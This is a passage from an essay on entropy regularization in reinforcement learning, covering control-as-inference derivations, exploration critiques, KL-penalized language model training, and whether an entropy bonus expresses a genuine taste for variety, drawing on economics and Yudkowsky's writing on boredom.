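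So a designer who wants to defend a particular amount of randomness must also defend a particular prior. This is easy when the prior describes something real, such as the existing behavior of people or a trained model, but harder when the prior is uniform because nobody had a reason to choose anything else.

### Fitting the policy instead of inferring the actions

So far the policy has been a posterior over actions. One can instead treat the policy as a parameter of the model and look for the value that makes success most probable. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton took this approach in 1997, and Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey applied it to Markov decision processes in 2006.

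Let x be the probability of action 1 in the two-action example. The probability of success is then

x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.368

This is largest at x = 1, so the best policy is deterministic, for the same reason as in the bus engine example.

Toussaint and Storkey used expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting models with unobserved quantities. Each round computes how often successful agents took each action under the current policy, then uses those proportions as the new policy. Here, each round multiplies the odds of action 1 by e.

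| Rounds | Probability of action 1 | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.684 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

This procedure produces the softmax policy at temperature 1 after one round, at temperature 0.5 after two, and at temperature 1/k after k rounds. In this problem, entropy regularization at a fixed temperature therefore gives the same policy as stopping the procedure early.

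The evidence lower bound contains the terms log ρ(a|s) − log π(a|s), where ρ is the fixed prior and π is the approximation. The entropy comes from the second term. If the prior could also be optimized, the best choice would be to set it equal to π, and the two terms would cancel. The entropy term therefore remains only because the prior is fixed.

Fitting the policy does not remove the optimism about luck. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a one-in-five chance of 3, the exponential still gives the gamble a higher probability of success, so the fitted policy always gambles. But without the entropy term, the exponential is no longer needed to keep the policy unchanged when a constant is added to the rewards. The probability of success can instead be proportional to the reward, so that the safe action succeeds one time in three and the gamble one time in five. The fitted policy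 then always chooses the safe action. For longer episodes, an extra variable can select one step at random, with the episode counted as a success if that step succeeds. This makes the overall probability of success proportional to the expected return.

With both changes, the probabilistic model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, with no bonus for randomness and no optimism. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call the Toussaint and Storkey method exact but prefer to describe it as planning by learning, because expectation-maximization changes the model's parameters, whereas inference normally leaves them fixed. The distinction is reasonable, and it means that the claim that inference produces entropy depends partly on what counts as inference.

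### Which entropies to count

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues find the same choice within inference, where ordinary conditioning includes the entropy of the actions and planning omits it. In the two-action example, only the action is unknown. Including the full entropy gives the softmax policy and a value of 2.313. Omitting it gives the deterministic policy and a value of 2, which an agent can actually collect. Including half of it gives a value of 2.063 and a probability of 0.881 for action 1, as at temperature 0.5.

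The paper shows more generally that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning mixes the objective for planning with the objective for ordinary conditioning. The weight on conditioning is the temperature multiplied by the risk parameter, and at a weight of 1 the mixture is ordinary conditioning. Setting the temperature therefore means choosing how far to move from planning toward conditioning, and the rules of probability do not determine that choice.

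In tests on six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, planning inference was competitive with the best existing methods on the four that were almost deterministic. It had a clear advantage over the most sophisticated competitor on the two with noticeably random dynamics.

Later work extends the scheme to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both minimize free energy. Its rule for planning, expected free energy, penalizes plans that lead away from preferred states or to ambiguous observations, and rewards plans that would teach the agent about unknown features of its environment. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) rewrites this rule as ordinary variational inference with extra entropy terms. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) argues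 that those terms are not enough for planning, because the objective still counts the entropy of the actions, and adds the correction that removes it. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without the correction or without the information-seeking terms.

They also say the correction stops the agent from counting on good luck, but it does so only if the calculation keeps the true odds. Otherwise the agent still takes the earlier gamble every time.

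These papers distinguish rewarding random actions from rewarding information seeking, which the phrase "entropy bonus" tends to conflate. Nuijten and colleagues tested whether agents seek information using a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. In such a maze, a bonus for policy entropy rewards the agent for choosing an arm at random. The terms that reward it for checking the cue concern its observations, and an agent can earn them while acting deterministically.

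### A distribution over whole policies

David Tolpin's *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return and keeps a distribution over policies instead of fitting the best one. This approach matches the softmax policy in a one-step choice, but the two differ when the agent can return to a state it has already visited.

Suppose an agent can stop or wait. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives no reward and is equally likely to end the episode or bring the agent back to the same choice. The two deterministic policies, always stopping and always waiting, have returns of 1 and 0, so the agent draws the stopping policy with probability 0.73. This probability doesn't depend on the chance of coming back, because always waiting earns nothing however many times the agent faces the choice.

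For the entropy-regularized agent at temperature 1, each return brings another entropy bonus. The soft value V of the choice satisfies

V = log(exp(V/2) + exp(1))

which gives V = 1.60 and a probability of stopping of only 0.55. If waiting leads back to the choice nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.22.

The average returns hardly differ. When the chance of return is one half, the regularized agent collects 0.71, compared with 0.73 for an agent that draws a policy and sticks to it. But an agent that has drawn the waiting policy waits every time, whereas the regularized agent draws again on each visit and may stop later. In Tolpin's grid worlds, soft actor-critic also gained entropy by pushing against the edges of the grid, where a move has no effect.

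Tolpin interprets the distribution as uncertainty about what the agent prefers. This gives the randomness a meaning it lacks in the standard model, but it doesn't explain why the agent should act on a random draw. If stopping is the preferred action with probability 0.73, an agent that always stops takes the preferred action 73 percent of the time, while an agent that draws its action from the distribution does so 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Inference can produce a belief about which action is best, but sampling from that belief is a separate decision that needs its own justification.

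Tolpin compares the method to Thompson sampling, in which a learning agent draws a possible environment from its beliefs and does what would be best there. Thompson sampling has a reason to randomize, since the agent sees the result of each draw and improves its beliefs. That reason doesn't apply to a planning problem with known rewards and dynamics, because the agent has nothing left to learn about them.

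### What the standard model ignores

The best-known objection to the inference argument comes from *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020). The paper observes that a learning agent must infer what its environment is like, and that the standard model leaves this inference problem out. The model computes the probability that an action is "optimal" from the expected reward alone, so it assigns the same probability to an action that certainly gives 0 and one that gives either +2 or −2.

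The test problem has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2 in one possible world and −2 in the other, and the agent considers the worlds equally likely. Every other action gives 0.999. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once and then settle on whichever action turned out best. Compared with an agent that knew the world from the start, this plan loses nothing in the good world and 3 in the bad one, for an average loss of 1.5. Thompson sampling loses 2 on average.

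The softmax agent expects a reward of 0 from action 2 and almost 1 from every other action. With 100 actions at temperature 1, it tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes. At temperature 0.1, it does so about once in 2.2 million. Raising the temperature helps, but even an agent that chooses uniformly at random tries action 2 only about once in 100 episodes. In the good world, the agent loses about 1 unit of reward for every episode of delay. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the entropy bonus as a principled way to explore, because the agent spreads its attempts over 98 actions from which it can learn nothing.

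O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the model by taking the exponential of the uncertain reward before averaging over the agent's beliefs. At temperature 1, action 2 gets a weight of 3.76, the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), compared with 2.72 for action 1. As the temperature falls, the agent becomes more likely to try action 2, and at 0.2 it does so 43 percent of the time. The resulting method, K-learning, keeps the softmax policy but adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely taken and changes the temperature on a schedule. Its average loss in the test problem is at most 2.2, regardless of the number of actions.

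Averaging exponentials is the same operation that made an agent using exact inference take bad gambles, but its effect depends on what the agent is uncertain about. A lottery's odds are just as poor after a hundred tickets, so an agent that is optimistic about them loses money on average with every ticket. If the agent is instead unsure of a fixed reward, one try reveals it, so a little optimism helps the agent learn while giving up little reward.

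Tarbouriech and colleagues take the repair further by computing the quantity that the optimality variables were supposed to represent, which is the probability, given what the agent knows, that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. One of their examples is a chain of states that ends in a reward of +1 or −1, each equally likely. At every state the agent can step right for a tiny negative reward or drop out. The only sensible plans are to drop out at once or to go all the way. A softmax agent chooses between the two actions with nearly equal probability at every state, so in a chain of 20 states it reaches the end about once in 524,000 episodes. Thompson sampling needs two episodes on average because it follows one plan for the whole episode.

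Even with correct beliefs, an agent that sampled its action afresh at each step would do as badly as the softmax agent, because the probability that stepping right is best is one half at every state. To do better, after one step to the right, the agent has to take into account that stepping right is sensible only as part of a plan based on a final reward of +1, and follow that plan to the end.

Because the exact probabilities are too hard to compute in most problems, Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. An entropy term turns up again, but with a separate temperature for each state and action. For an action with expected reward r, uncertainty σ and probability λ of a visit, the agent counts the reward as

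r + σ√(−2 log λ)

The extra amount combines a bonus for uncertainty with a weighted entropy term, and both vanish as σ goes to zero. In the two-action example with expected rewards of 2 and 1, an agent equally unsure of both takes action 1 with probability 0.66 when σ is 1, 0.79 when σ is 0.5, and 0.99 when σ is 0.1. The agent's choices become less random as it learns, so nobody has to lower a temperature by hand.

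Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the total loss from learning grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step goes to zero. They built a simplified version for neural networks and tested it on 57 Atari games with five seeds. It needed about half as many frames to match the peak score of the same agent without an entropy term, and about two-thirds as many to match the peak score of the agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

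These results support using entropy during learning, in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, but not a policy that still randomizes at a fixed temperature after learning is finished. VAPOR's solution to the chain is deterministic from the first step.

### A device for designing algorithms

Someone who uses the standard model can accept all this and keep the model. Levine's case for it, made two years before the objection, rests mainly on its usefulness for designing algorithms. Once a control problem is written as an inference problem, a designer can use existing approximation methods from statistics, or adapt the model to an agent that sees only part of the state. Soft actor-critic is a working algorithm that came out of this approach.

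O'Donoghue and colleagues largely agree. They grant that such algorithms perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty, are often easy to implement, and combine well with neural networks. They say one may treat the "probabilities" as dummy variables in a calculation, as long as nobody takes them for the agent's real beliefs about which action is best.

This is a good defence of the method, but it gives up the stronger claim that made the inference argument interesting here. If the optimality variables are a device, the entropy term is a by-product of that device. Its justification has to come from how well the resulting agents perform, and a designer who leaves the term out does not break the rules of probability.

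### Language models as updated priors

The inference view is at its most convincing when developers train language models with a KL penalty, because the prior is then a real object. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, treats this training as updating a belief. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the ideal result gives each text x the probability

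π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)

where π₀ is the original model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model to this target. The penalty therefore has an explanation. Without it, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring texts, and everything else that the original model had learned about the range of reasonable text would be lost.

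The assumptions are easier to justify for text generation than for a robot. There is no need to invent a uniform prior over all possible strings of text. Sampling is also easier to justify, because a developer may well want many different good answers, and conditioning does describe what good text looks like.

The temperature is still a free choice. In the usual model of human comparisons, a difference of 1 in reward means that raters prefer the higher-reward answer 73 percent of the time, or by odds of e to 1. At temperature 1, training multiplies the odds between the two answers by e. At temperature 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, as if there were ten times as much evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a weak penalty as an update on nearly certain evidence and a strong one as only a modest update.

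This choice determines how much variety remains. Suppose the original model gives four acceptable answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Reward differences this small would be hard to detect in human ratings.

| Temperature | Probabilities of the four answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.280 |
| 1 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.22, 0.12 | 1.318 |
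| 0.1 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.31, 0.43 | 1.241 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.001 |

At temperature 0.01, the model that exactly optimises the objective has almost no variety, so a developer who sees a trained model repeat itself cannot conclude that training went wrong. The objective does not favour variety in itself. Entropy rises slightly at temperature 1 because the reward favours answers that were less likely under the original model. If all four rewards were equal, the probabilities would stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at every temperature, and any answer that the original model rarely gave would remain equally rare.

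Training only approximates the target, so a model can also end up with less variety than the target has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. The penalties produce a higher learned reward at the same distance, but they don't improve the quality that the reward is meant to measure. Stopping early keeps the model near its prior, but the proof that training converges to the Bayesian target doesn't cover early stopping.

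Estimating the target directly can show whether a model's answers lost variety because the target is too sharp or because training was imperfect. A developer would draw many answers from the original model, weight each by exp(r/τ), and measure the variety of the weighted sample. If the trained model's answers are about as varied as this sample, the temperature or the reward is responsible for the loss of variety, and if they are much less varied, imperfect training is. The comparison works only while the model stays fairly close to the original, because otherwise a handful of rare answers carry nearly all the weight.

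## Whether an instrumental derivation rules out valuing variety

Suppose that one of the two derivations had no gaps. It would then be tempting to argue as follows:

1. The entropy term follows from planning for the worst case, or from treating the choice of actions as inference.
2. Whatever follows from another aim is only a means to that aim.
3. Therefore the entropy term expresses no value placed on variety.

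Premise 1 needs qualifying, because the entropy term follows from robustness only for reward errors of a particular shape, and from inference only if one counts the entropy of the actions. But even if both derivations held everywhere, the conclusion would not follow, because premise 2 is false.

### From "derivable as a means" to "only a means"

A derivation showing that a certain aim gives someone a reason to do something does not show that everyone who does it has that aim. Wanting to save money is a reason to cook at home, but many people who cook at home would still do so if restaurants were free.

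Something that starts as a means can also become an end in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) uses boredom as an example. Animals that tire of repetition explore more, and exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so evolution favored boredom. But people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. A complete and correct evolutionary derivation of boredom would not change that.

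Similarly, a designer might add the entropy term purely to protect against errors in the reward. But soft actor-critic contains no adversary and no estimate of how wrong the reward might be. In the two-action example at temperature 1, it gives up 0.269 of expected reward whether or not the reward is correct. The program does not represent the designer's aim, and entropy is a term in its objective just as reward is. One can doubt that a program values anything, but if it can be said to pursue reward for its own sake, it is hard to see why the same should not be said of entropy.

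A weaker version of the argument does work. The derivations undercut the entropy term as evidence that an agent or its designer cares about variety, because they give another explanation for the term, but they don't settle whether either does. The theorem is equally true for a designer who likes variety, so one would have to ask the designer to learn whether they wanted entropy only for robustness.

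### A mind without boredom

Most engineers don't need to ask what the entropy term expresses, but the question matters more to people who worry about what a very capable maximizer would do with the future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks this future would have lost almost everything worthwhile, even though each moment, taken alone, is as good as the mind could make it.

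Yudkowsky also argues that a capable mind would not acquire boredom automatically. Any maximizer has to explore before it knows what works best, but a paperclip maximizer would search less for better methods as searching yielded less, and then use the best known method over and over. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, one reader objected that a mind of roughly human ability that keeps doing the same thing is probably stuck with a method that is only locally best, so capable minds would tend to dislike repetition. Another put the chance of humanlike boredom at "medium" for an evolved alien species and "low" for a paperclip maximizer.

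Even if the critics are right about exploration, their point concerns boredom as a means of finding something better. An agent that dislikes repetition because it might be missing something better loses that reason once it knows there is nothing better to find.

An entropy bonus makes the agent give every option some probability at any positive temperature, but this is a poor remedy for the endless replay in Yudkowsky's case. Suppose the best experience is worth 10 and a million others are worth nothing. At temperature 0.5, the agent picks the best experience 99.8 percent of the time, which is close to the endless replay. At temperature 1, it picks the best one about 2 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely near temperature 0.72, and the agent does not look for experiences nearly as good as the best on either side of that point. This example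 contains no such experiences, but an agent that valued variety in any ordinary sense would not settle for the worthless ones instead.

A reader of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* replied that many people happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Since not everyone shares Yudkowsky's taste for variety, the thought experiment doesn't prove that variety has final value. But it gives people who believe this a reason to ask whether a given objective would protect variety.

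### A taste for variety or a crowd with fixed tastes

Economists have long used the softmax formula, which they call the logit model, to describe what people buy. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988), in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, showed that the same demand follows from two quite different accounts of buyers.

The usual account applies the earlier model of hidden payoffs to a population of consumers. Suppose the average consumer values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, and each consumer also has their own hidden payoffs. Out of 1,000 consumers, about 731 buy tea and 269 buy coffee.

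Anderson and colleagues replaced the crowd with a single representative consumer whose utility includes an entropy term and no randomness. This consumer maximizes utility by spending 73.1 percent of the budget on tea and 26.9 percent on coffee, because that mix gives more utility than tea alone. Here the entropy term measures how mixed the basket is, and Anderson and colleagues interpret it as a taste for variety.

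The two accounts match in total welfare as well as in sales. Galichon (2026), in *The role of entropy in the logit model*, states the identity, which for tea and coffee reads

average over the crowd of the best total = max over shares π of [2π(tea) + π(coffee) + H(π)]

Both sides equal 2.313. The entropy on the right comes from differences in taste between the people on the left. If those tastes are permanent, every tea drinker drinks tea every day, and nobody has or wants variety. If people instead draw new tastes each morning, each will drink both, but only because their favourite keeps changing. An economist who sees only total sales cannot tell these cases apart.

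With the representative consumer, the entropy term stands for a love of variety, because the shares describe what one consumer gets. In reinforcement learning, the policy gives the probability of each action, but the agent takes only one.

### Nature, regret and careless choices

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a broader class of choosers that maximize expected utility minus a convex penalty on the choice probabilities. In entropy regularization, the penalty for a probability p is τ p log p. They work out which patterns of choice fit such a model. If the ratio between the probabilities of any two items stays the same whatever else is on the menu, the penalty must be the entropy one, apart from terms that don't affect choices.

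So choice data can reveal the formula but not the reason behind it, and Fudenberg and colleagues describe several possible reasons. The chooser may prefer to randomize. Or carrying out a decision accurately may take effort, and the chooser tolerates some mistakes to save effort. In that second case the randomness is a defect, and a chooser with better control would choose less randomly.

They also prove an equivalence with hedging. A hostile Nature adds an amount ε to the utility of each item to make the chooser's expected total as small as possible, and pays a cost for making the additions small. For the entropy case, Nature's cost for each item is τ exp(−ε/τ), and its best choice is

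ε = −τ log p

These are the changes that the earlier adversary, who could only raise rewards, made. Guarding against that adversary seems less odd if, as Fudenberg and colleagues suggest, the chooser fears regret. An option given a low probability might turn out to have been very good, and mixing reduces the fear of having passed it up.

Some people seem to randomize on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), whose subjects deliberately picked different options from two copies of the same menu at the same time. They also report that 29 percent of subjects in an experiment chose to pay for a coin flip that would decide for them. These people may have liked variety, or they may have been hedging because they were unsure what they wanted. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the choices from identical menus consistent with hedging.

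### Wanting a longer menu

A person can also value having options without wanting to use more than one of them. David Kreps studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). The person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. Kreps assumed that a menu is never worse than a shorter one contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a still longer menu brings none either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if unsure of their future tastes:

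value of a menu = Σ over possible tastes of (the best item on the menu, given those tastes)

For example, someone books a restaurant on Monday for Friday. They have a 60 percent chance of wanting fish and a 40 percent chance of wanting meat. The dish they want will be worth 10 to them and the other 4. On Monday, the expected value is 7.6 for a fish restaurant, 6.4 for a steakhouse and 10 for a restaurant that serves both. The person would therefore give up as much as 2.4 to have both dishes on the menu, even though they will eat only one of them.

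The soft value has the same form. In the two-door problem, the regularized agent valued the left door at 2.313, although the better of the two actions available there earned only 2. An agent that expected to learn its tastes after passing through the door would assign it the same value if those tastes varied according to the Gumbel distribution. So the regularized agent's willingness to give up reward to reach a state with more options could look like an ordinary preference for flexibility.

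A person can like having options without being uncertain about their future tastes. Someone who knows they will order fish, but enjoys having a choice, can rank menus in the same way as someone who is unsure what they will want. Kreps proved that any such ranking can be represented *as if* it came from uncertainty about future tastes, whether or not it did.

### Entropy as the goal and reward as the means

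It is also possible to turn the usual order around. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to follow as wide a range of future paths as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it has no reward from outside. It maximizes the discounted sum, over all future steps, of

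α × (entropy of its action) + β × (entropy of the next state, given the action)

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the entropy-regularized objective at temperature 1 with every reward set to zero. Food, safety and shelter matter to the agent because they keep it alive, and a dead agent has only one available action. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the traditional view that curiosity evolved to serve reward.

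An agent that maximizes only entropy can still come to prefer eating. Suppose the agent has two actions at every step while it is alive, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it never dies, its future entropy has a value of log 2/(1 − 0.9), or 6.93 nats. Suppose it is about to starve, and it can either eat, which leads to a safe future with value 6.93, or wander off and die, which has value 0. The softmax formula gives eating a weight of exp(0.9 × 6.93), which is 512, and wandering a weight of 1, so the agent eats with probability 0.998.

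Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, their agent roamed through all the rooms when it had energy and headed almost straight for food when it did not. A food-maximizing agent that acted at random just often enough to survive equally long spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse could reach its food by luring a cat around an obstacle. The entropy-seeking mouse went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90 percent of cases. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero, and it learned to stay upright, walk, jump and spin.

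*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything. In a five-by-five grid, two food sources run out and refill, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by going there. The entropy-seeking agent kept travelling between the two. Agents based on active inference mostly stayed near one source, even though their preferences treated all living states alike. Agents based on empowerment, which seek states where their actions most influence what they will observe, also mostly stayed near one source.

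These agents illustrate the problem with premise 2. In their case, eating follows from the pursuit of entropy. If whatever follows from another aim were only a means, food would be only a means for everyone. But the simulations don't explain why a person eats, and for the same reason the robustness theorem doesn't explain why a person might want variety.

The simulations also do not show that living animals pursue entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues support the principle mostly by showing that the resulting behaviour looks lively and purposeful, but several other motives could produce such behaviour. For example, a real mouse that varies its route may be harder to catch. The simulated mouse gains no such benefit, because the simulated cat doesn't learn its habits.

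The choice between plain entropy and a KL penalty separates entropy as a goal from entropy as a hedge. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that their agents need plain entropy. Under a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy, the agents would no longer favor states with more actions. In the starvation example, a living agent that acts at random and a dead agent would both have a penalty of zero, so the agent would eat only half the time. The repaired version of the robustness argument, with an adversary who can lower rewards, leads to the KL penalty, so it gives an agent no reason to stay alive for the sake of its options.

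### Three tests

If one formula allows so many interpretations, one has to look at what happens when circumstances change.

Randomness that only serves to handle uncertainty should disappear when the uncertainty does. In the search problem without memory, Eysenbach and Levine's square-root rule gives the more likely action a probability of 0.91 when the agent is 99 percent sure of it, 0.99 when it is 99.99 percent sure, and 1 when it is certain, so the randomness serves only the search. A softmax agent with a fixed temperature takes the better action 73 percent of the time however certain anyone is about the rewards. A designer who values randomness only as a way to handle uncertainty would lower the temperature as the reward estimates improved.

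In a fully known world, the softmax agent at temperature 1 would give up as much as 0.313 in value to keep the second action available, because losing it would reduce the value of its position from 2.313 to 2. Marketing researchers use shopping data to answer similar questions about variety. *Modeling Consumer Demand for Variety* estimates, for individual households, how much money would make up for a shop removing each flavour of yogurt.

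The individual figures matter because the same average loss can be spread differently across people. If the shop in the earlier example stops selling coffee, the average loss is 0.313 in both accounts. In a population of variety lovers, each person would lose 0.313. In the crowd with fixed tastes, the 269 coffee drinkers would lose 1.16 each on average, and the tea drinkers would lose nothing.

Testing whether an agent gives up reward for variety can also miss a weak preference. In the zero-temperature limit, the regularized agent gives up no reward, but Jhaveri and colleagues proved that it still picks the most random of the equally good policies. Someone who liked variety only as a tie-breaker would behave in much the same way and would give up no reward for it.

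Someone who wanted the randomness only for learning could switch it off after training without losing anything they wanted, but someone who relies on the worst-case guarantee would lose that guarantee.

| Why the agent randomizes | When the rewards are certain | Would it pay to keep randomizing? | Can one switch it off after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn | Stops | No | Yes |
| To hedge against wrong rewards | Stops | No | Only if the rewards are right |
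| Because accurate choices take effort | Continues | No, it would pay for better control | Yes, if control improves |
| Because it likes to randomize | Continues | Yes | Not without a loss |

An entropy-regularized agent with a fixed temperature behaves as the last row describes, though its designer may well belong in one of the rows above. Both can be true, just as evolution can select for exploration while people want novelty.

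### Randomness without variety

So far "variety" and "randomness" have been nearly interchangeable. They are different things, and an agent can have either without the other.

Suppose someone has ten days and two activities, hiking and painting. If they toss a coin each morning, the ten choices have 6.93 nats of entropy, the maximum possible. They will still spend all ten days on the same activity about once in 512 times, and nearly half the time they will have a run of at least four identical days. If they plan to alternate instead, the entropy is zero because nothing is random, but they are certain to spend five days on each activity.

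An entropy-regularized agent at temperature 1 gives no extra credit for planned alternation between hiking and painting. Suppose each activity is worth 1 per day. Ten days of hiking and ten days of alternation both score 10, because neither schedule has any entropy, while the coin tosses score 16.93. If hiking is worth 2 and painting 1, ten days of hiking score 20 and alternation scores 15, so the agent would choose hiking every day over alternating.

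A further test is therefore to offer the agent a fixed schedule with the same mix of activities as its random policy. Someone who wants variety should be happy with the schedule and might prefer it, but someone hedging against an opponent should refuse it, because the opponent could read it. The entropy-regularized agent also refuses, so in this respect it is more like the person hedging than the person who wants variety.

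One can make an agent value variety more directly. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* suggested assigning value to whole sequences, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, instead of to each fruit separately. In reinforcement learning, one can include yesterday's activity in the state and subtract an amount c from the reward whenever the agent repeats it. If hiking is worth 2 and painting is worth 1, hiking every day earns 2 − c per day, while alternating averages 1.5. When c exceeds 0.5, the best policy is to alternate deterministically. The agent needs no entropy bonus, and its preferences are consistent with expected utility theory.

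Policy entropy also tends to reward variation at the wrong level. Yudkowsky points out that nobody wants to be bored by breathing, which repeats the same movements all day, or by the general practice of learning from evidence. People mind repetition at a level between these two, in how they spend an afternoon or a year. A robot's policy usually chooses motor commands many times a second, so an entropy bonus on those commands makes the robot's movements less regular while it does the same job every day.

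### Duplicate actions and units of measurement

Entropy, like the uniform prior, depends on how one lists the options. Gérard Debreu raised this difficulty in a 1960 review of the book in which Duncan Luce proposed the rule behind the softmax formula. Debreu imagined a person who chooses a recording of Debussy over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times in five, regardless of who conducts the Beethoven. If the shop stocks two recordings of the symphony and the person is indifferent between them, Luce's rule gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, so adding a second recording of the less popular piece makes Beethoven the more likely choice.

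This happens because the rule keeps the ratio between any two options' probabilities the same on every menu. It therefore takes no account of the two Beethoven recordings being more like each other than like the Debussy, although one would expect them to compete mainly with each other.

Adding a duplicate action can raise the entropy of an agent's actions while reducing the variety of its outcomes. Suppose a vending machine has one button for soup and one for salad, and both meals are equally good. The entropy-regularized agent presses each button half the time, so the entropy of both its button presses and its meals is 0.693 nats. If the owner adds a second soup button, the agent presses each button a third of the time, and the entropy of its presses rises to 1.099 nats. But it now gets soup two-thirds of the time, so the entropy of its meals falls to 0.637 nats. Given a choice between the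 two machines, the agent would prefer the one with the extra soup button.

Continuous actions have no list of options to duplicate, but their entropy depends on the units used to measure them. The entropy of a uniform choice over a range is the logarithm of the range's width. For a driver who picks a speed at random between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, the width is 50 and the entropy is 3.91. In kilometres per second, the width is 0.0139 and the entropy is −4.28. If every trip has the same number of steps, changing the units subtracts the same constant from every policy's total and has no effect on which policy is best. But the change matters a great deal if the agent can prolong the trip. At temperature 1, each step of random driving earns a bonus of 3.91 in one unit and incurs a penalty of 4.28 in the other. The choice of unit therefore gives one agent a reason to keep driving and the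 other a reason to stop, whereas a person's liking for variety does not depend on the units.

### Whether state entropy comes closer

State entropy looks more promising because it depends on where the agent goes. An agent with a state-entropy bonus gains nothing from extra buttons that lead to the same place.

State-entropy regularization also has a robustness derivation, from Ashlag and colleagues, so someone could repeat the argument from premises 1 to 3 with state entropy in place of policy entropy, but it would fail at the same step.

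Whether state entropy measures variety depends on how one computes it. The usual version averages over many episodes before taking the entropy. One can instead take the entropy of the visits within each episode and then average. If the state is the day's activity, the ten-day schedules compare as follows, in nats:

| Schedule | Total policy entropy | Entropy of average visits | Average entropy within one run |
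|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking every day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss, then the same activity for ten days | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A coin toss every day | 6.931 | 0.693 | 0.640 |
| Planned alternation | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A person who tosses a coin once to choose between hiking and painting, then does the same thing for ten days, gets the maximum score under the usual version, because the two activities are equally common across all possible runs. This version measures diversity across possible lives, or across many copies of an agent, and only the measure in the last column covers variety within a life.

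Someone who cares about variety within a life would want the long fixed detour that made the one-episode calculation a mistake in the robustness experiments. The same change to the calculation therefore makes the bonus a worse hedge but a better expression of a taste for variety, which is some evidence that hedging and valuing variety are different aims.

Even the within-run version ignores order, so five days of hiking followed by five of painting get the same 0.693 as alternating between the two. It also favors equal time in every state, so, rewards aside, the agent has a reason to visit unpleasant states as often as pleasant ones.

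The entropy of the next state, which the maximum occupancy principle includes when β is positive, has a different weakness, because it rewards unpredictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so the agent moved at random there whatever it tried to do. With a larger β, the agent spent more time in that room. The agent was less drawn to the room when it looked further ahead, because it could not reliably reach food from there. In the ten-day example, both activities have predictable results, so this kind of entropy is zero for all four schedules.

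The hardest problem is deciding which states are different. Yudkowsky notes that a video game level is still the same level when its pixels change colour. If the background can take any of 256 shades and each counts as a separate state, playing one level forever can earn up to 5.55 nats. A designer can prevent this by treating all the shades as one state, but must then decide whether two levels, two games or two friendships also count as one.

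Yudkowsky suggests that something is new if there is still something to learn from it. By that standard, a sequence of coin tosses has no novelty, however much entropy it has. Rewarding that kind of novelty would require a bonus other than entropy, and the designer would still have to specify which things are worth learning.
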